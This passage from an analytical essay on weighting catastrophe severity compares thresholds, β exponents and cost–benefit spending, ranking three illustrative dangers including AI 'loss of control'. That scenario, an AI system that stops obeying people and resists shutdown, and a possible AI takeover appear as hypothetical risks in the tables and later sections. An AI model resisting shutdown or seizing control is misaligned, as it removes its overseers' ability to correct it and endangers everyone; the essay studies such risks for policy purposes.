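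*Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests ALARP (reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable") as a way around infinite severity, but ALARP alone doesn't solve the problem. It lets an operator stop when the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If extinction is infinitely bad, no finite cost is disproportionate to any reduction in its probability, so the operator could never stop. ALARP becomes usable once somebody puts a finite figure on the harm, which the total weight also requires.

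### Choosing β

Smooth weighting still requires an arbitrary choice, but of a parameter instead of a point on the scale of deaths. Researchers can in principle estimate α from a record of disasters, but no such record could establish β, which expresses how much worse people consider one disaster than another. Critics who call a threshold of 50 deaths arbitrary can therefore ask why β should be 1 and not 1.2. Raising β from 1 to 1.2 gives an extinction about 24 times as much weight relative to an event that kills 1,000 people.

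β = 1 does have a principle behind it, that each death counts the same, and no casualty number has anything similar. It also avoids the dispute over what counts as one event. A historian can record a war with a million deaths as one event or as 1,000 clashes with 1,000 deaths each. At β = 1, the total is a million either way. At β = 2, the single war weighs 1,000 times as much as the clashes together, although the same people died. An analyst who uses any other β has to settle the definition of an event before calculating anything.

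A high β is also a poor way to express the belief that extinction is special. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99 percent of humanity and killing everyone was greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 percent. To match that view, β would have to be at least 69, and an event that killed half of humanity would then weigh practically nothing beside one that killed everyone. A better way to express Parfit's view is to keep β near 1 and add a separate term for the expected loss of the future, using a curve for the chance of recovery. The weight would still have no cut point, although it might rise very steeply as the number of survivors neared zero.

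If severity is weighted by N^β alone, a small change in severity never causes a large change in priority at any ordinary β. Even at β = 2, an event with 51 deaths weighs only about 8 percent more than one with 49, and killing everyone weighs only 2 percent more than killing 99 percent. A company would gain little by lowering its estimate from 51 deaths to 49.

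## What would smooth weighting change about priorities for AI?

An agency that replaces a line with a smooth weighting will spend its money differently only if its ranking of dangers changes. Three AI dangers are enough to test whether it would: a cyberattack on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, an engineered pandemic, and a loss of control, in which an AI system stops obeying people and resists being shut down.

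### Three dangers, four rankings

The first table lists three possible outcomes for each danger and the chance of each over a decade. All the numbers are illustrative. The chances of the two deadliest pandemic outcomes are close to the superforecasters' medians in the 2022 tournament, if the risk is the same in every decade to 2100. The other numbers have no source.

| Danger | Smaller event | Larger event | Everyone dies |
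|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 100 deaths, 1 in 5 | 10,000 deaths, 1 in 100 | No chance |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 million deaths, 1 in 50 | 1 billion deaths, 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss of control | 1,000 deaths, 1 in 100 | 1 million deaths, 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The second table shows each danger's score and rank under four methods.

| Danger | Extinction line (chance that everyone dies) | 50-death threshold (chance of more than 50 deaths) | β = 1 (expected deaths) | β = 1.5 (total weight) |
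|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0 (third) | 21% (first) | 120 (third) | 10,200 (third) |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 100,000 (second) | 2.1% (second) | 1.1 million (first) | 39 billion (second) |
| Loss of control | 1 in 10,000 (first) | 1.1% (third) | 801,000 (second) | 72 billion (first) |

The cyberattack ranks first under the 50-death threshold, although its expected deaths are less than one six-thousandth of those from either other danger. Counting events above a threshold is equivalent to setting β to 0 for those events. Under a smooth weighting, the cyberattack would stay ahead of the pandemic only if β were below about 0.24. At β = 1 it ranks last, and large errors in the illustrative numbers wouldn't change that, because it would have to kill thousands of times as many people to catch up.

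The order of the other two dangers is much more sensitive to β. Loss of control is ten times as likely as the pandemic to kill everyone, but a pandemic that kills a billion people is ten times as likely as a loss of control that kills everyone. Killing everyone weighs 8 times as much as killing a billion people at β = 1, and about 23 times as much at β = 1.5. Loss of control ranks above the pandemic once β exceeds about 1.16.

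Adding a separate term for the lost future also changes the order, even at β = 1. If people recover from every disaster that leaves survivors, loss of control ranks first once extinction also destroys more than about 3.3 billion future lives. Even a civilization with a 20 percent risk of extinction every century could expect about ten times that many. Anyone who gives future people much weight will therefore rank these two dangers the same way with or without an extinction line.

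### Ordinary cost–benefit analysis

Ranking risks does not determine how much to spend on them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose that governments set spending with the cost–benefit analysis they already use for road safety and pollution. They focus on catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade. That gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Ord's AI figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it is for existential catastrophe, which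 might leave most people alive.

Shulman and Thornley list measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, with at most $10 billion going to AI safety and governance. They assume these measures together would cut the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

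Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, that cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. U.S. agencies value lives by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks. If people pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, a life is worth $7 million, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range. The saved lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays at the start and benefits only after ten years, so they discount the benefit by 7 percent a year. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

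They deliberately chose inputs that count against their proposal. If they instead assume a cut of 0.5 points, which they consider a better guess, and use a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The weak point is the size of the cut, which nobody can measure. They defend 0.1 points by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the evidence and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. With their other inputs, the program breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points.

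The case for the pandemic measures involves less guesswork. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect those measures to cost.

Their method is close to β = 1 because it values saved lives in proportion to their number, though it counts only American lives. Leaving out catastrophes with fewer than 5 billion deaths is harmless when the aim is to show that a program is worth at least its cost, but it would be a serious mistake when comparing dangers. In the illustration above, it would remove the billion-death outcome, which accounts for 91 percent of the pandemic's expected deaths.

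### How much would an extinction-focused policy add?

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government guided by cost–benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. Most of the best ways to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, also save present lives cheaply, so cost–benefit analysis would already justify funding them.

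They also expect steeply diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak would then cut the overall risk from 1 percent to half a percent. If a detection network had already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same research would cut the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

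Nuclear war is an exception. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent but the existential risk from it at only 0.1 percent, so preventing one would do much more to save present lives than to prevent extinction. Refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, would help prevent extinction but save few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges with what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people, which at $5 a year per American would come to $1.65 billion a year.

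Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much more risk an extinction-focused government would remove, and diminishing returns alone don't make that extra reduction low in value. In the pathogen example, a third measure that halved the remaining quarter of a percentage point of risk would remove only an eighth of a point. But if extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, that reduction would save 12.5 trillion lives in expectation. People who accept such figures would want to keep spending long after ordinary cost–benefit analysis had ceased to justify it. Shulman and Thornley reply that voters wouldn't support a government that imposed such costs on them.

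### Are lives worth saving more in normal times?

Grilo goes further and argues that people who care about the long run should prioritize saving lives in ordinary years over saving them in catastrophes. In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, he divides the world population at the start of a year by the population at its end. If 99 percent of people die, this ratio is 100. He assumes that the value of saving a life is proportional to the ratio, because one extra person speeds up humanity's progress more when fewer people are left. He also assumes that saving a life costs the same whatever the ratio is, and that the ratio follows a power law. From the superforecasters' answers in the tournament, he calculates an exponent of 0.153. This exponent describes population ratios, so it isn't comparable with the α of death tolls.

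When the ratio is 1,000 times as high, each saved life is worth 1,000 times as much. But the probability density falls by a factor of about 2,900, so the expected value of saving a life is 35 percent as high. With Grilo's own guess about extinction risk, it is 11.5 percent.

Grilo's conclusion depends on comparing exact ratios, but a danger covers a range of ratios, and the ranges get wider as the ratio rises. With the same exponent, a year in which 99 to 99.9 percent of people die is only about 1.4 times less likely than one in which 90 to 99 percent die, while each life saved in it is worth ten times as much. The more extreme range therefore counts for about seven times as much, which reverses Grilo's conclusion.

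A reader named Stan made this objection to Grilo's similar calculation for wars. Using an exponent of 1.60, Grilo had concluded that spending to save lives in wars 1,000 times as deadly should be about 63,000 times smaller. Stan instead compared wars that kill 10 to 100 people with wars that kill 100,000 to a million, and Grilo calculated that the smaller wars cause 251 times as many expected deaths. Grilo accepted that comparing ranges may be the better way to think about preventing wars.

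Even the factor of 251 is doubtful, because 1.60 is probably a density exponent, like those other researchers report for whole wars. If so, α is 0.60, and the deadlier wars cause about 40 times as many expected deaths as the smaller ones. Stan also noted that anyone trying to reduce military deaths in the twentieth century should have focused first on wars between great powers.

Grilo is right, though, that priorities can't depend on size alone. He criticizes a report by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge that compared a nuclear terrorist attack killing 100,000 people with a nuclear war killing a billion. The report concluded that, all else equal, preventing the war would be 10,000 times as effective. At β = 1, that advantage disappears if the war is 10,000 times less likely than the attack.

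The other objections concern Grilo's assumptions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a co-author of a 2020 paper on defenses against extinction, doubted that a life costs the same to save at every severity. He imagined a catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of killing 90 percent of people, and a measure that would lower the toll to 89 percent. The measure would save 0.01 percent of humanity on average, or about 800,000 people. Whether that is cheaper than saving lives in ordinary years depends on the measure's price, which can't be calculated from a formula based on population.

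Cotton-Barratt also objected that the power law makes extinction practically impossible, because the ratio would have to be infinite, and that it leaves out dragon kings (outliers far larger than the distribution predicts), which he thinks a new technology could easily produce. Grilo replied that the tail for war deaths does get flatter for years in which 0.01 to 0.1 percent of humanity dies, but falls faster than a power law beyond that. That steep part seems to depend largely on the Thirty Years' War, so it is weak evidence about AI.

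Lasting damage to institutions could make saving lives in a catastrophe even more valuable. Another reader, David, suggested that saving those lives might prevent a collapse, reduce the chance of global totalitarianism, and leave people with better values when they build powerful AI. Grilo answered that his formula already makes lives in catastrophes more valuable. But his result is sensitive to how much more. If the value of a life rose with the ratio to the power 1.2 instead of 1, even his comparison of exact ratios would favor the worst catastrophes under the superforecasters' exponent.

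Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about nuclear war, which they call an existential risk factor. Even if billions survived, a war could make humanity more vulnerable to the next danger and change which societies shape the future, including which control the most powerful AI systems. Like the trajectory impact in MacAskill and Assadi's formula, this harm doesn't appear in a death toll, so N^β doesn't include it at any value of β.

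### When smooth weighting still favors the largest events

An agency can drop the extinction line and still spend most of its money on the largest disasters. Large events dominate the total when β is at least α, and the tournament's forecasts for AI implied an α of 0.60 to 0.75. An α of 1.60 would be hard to reconcile with those forecasts, because it would make killing a tenth of humanity about 40 times as likely as killing everyone. An AI expert who puts extinction at 3 percent would then have to give the lesser catastrophe an impossible probability of 119 percent.

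A separate cluster of takeovers has the same effect whatever the rest of the curve looks like. In the illustration, 99.9 percent of the expected deaths from loss of control come from the 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies. For biological weapons, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) also found that reducing the risk of extinction can be more cost-effective than reducing smaller risks. The paper counts future generations, so its result supports a focus on the largest events but doesn't show that β = 1 alone would lead to that focus.

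Smooth weighting makes a bigger difference to the choice of defenses against a single danger. Cotton-Barratt's paper divides defenses into prevention, which stops a disaster from starting, response, which stops it from becoming global, and resilience, which stops it from killing everyone. Suppose a pathogen has a 10 percent chance of escaping, a 10 percent chance of then spreading worldwide and killing a billion people, and, if it does, a 1 percent chance of going on to kill everyone. Halving any of these chances halves the risk of extinction, so the three defenses are equally valuable under an extinction line. At β = 1, halving the chance of escape or of worldwide spread saves about 15 times as many lives on average as halving the chance that a global pandemic kills everyone.

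Cotton-Barratt accepts that society should lean toward prevention and response, because they serve goals besides avoiding extinction. *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* similarly recommends putting the prevention of any nuclear war ahead of preventing or preparing for the worst ones. For AI, this favors making systems less likely to cause harm over building refuges for the survivors of a takeover.

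### The numbers that decide the order

The ranking of AI dangers therefore depends on both β and the tail exponent, as well as the chance of a separate cluster of takeovers and the cost of removing a unit of risk. Small changes in the chance of a takeover can matter as much as the choice of β. In the illustration, at β = 1, loss of control ranks above the pandemic once the chance of loss of control killing everyone passes about 1 in 7,300 per decade. The median superforecaster's estimate for extinction caused by AI works out to about 1 in 2,000 per decade, and the median AI expert's to about 1 in 260.

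Economists have tried to work out how much spending such risks justify. In a model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who faces a risk of about 1 percent would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. The model assumes this payment eliminates the risk, so the figure measures the value of eliminating it and doesn't show how much a given amount of spending would reduce it.

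Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes into account how effectively spending reduces the risk. He asks how much people who care only about their own lives would pay to reduce a one-time risk of extinction from AI over the next decade or so. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove up to half of it, and the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the best choice is 8.3 percent. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified.

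In Jones's model, it is best to spend nothing on reducing the risk if the risk is low and spending is ineffective. With his other baseline values, his equation implies that spending becomes worthwhile above a risk of about 0.24 percent. The AI experts' median estimate, about 0.38 percent per decade, would then justify spending around 5 percent of GDP a year, while the superforecasters' median, about 0.05 percent, would justify none.

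The result depends on the assumed cost of removing risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion, about 1.4 percent of a year's U.S. GDP, would remove about 0.5 percent of the risk from AI. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to remove about 5 percent of the risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war combined, so their measures would be about 11 times as effective per dollar. If spending on AI safety were that effective, Jones's equation would justify some of it even at the superforecasters' level of risk. The two assumptions may be compatible, because the cheapest and most neglected measures should remove far more risk per dollar than an average program.

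Differences in cost matter most when comparing dangers with similar totals. At β = 1, the pandemic's expected deaths are only about 1.4 times those from loss of control, so spending a billion dollars to remove 1 percent of the pandemic danger would save fewer lives than spending it to remove 2 percent of the danger from loss of control. Differences in cost are much less likely to make the cyberattack a priority. Halving that danger would save 60 lives on average, while cutting the pandemic danger by a hundredth of a percent would save 110.
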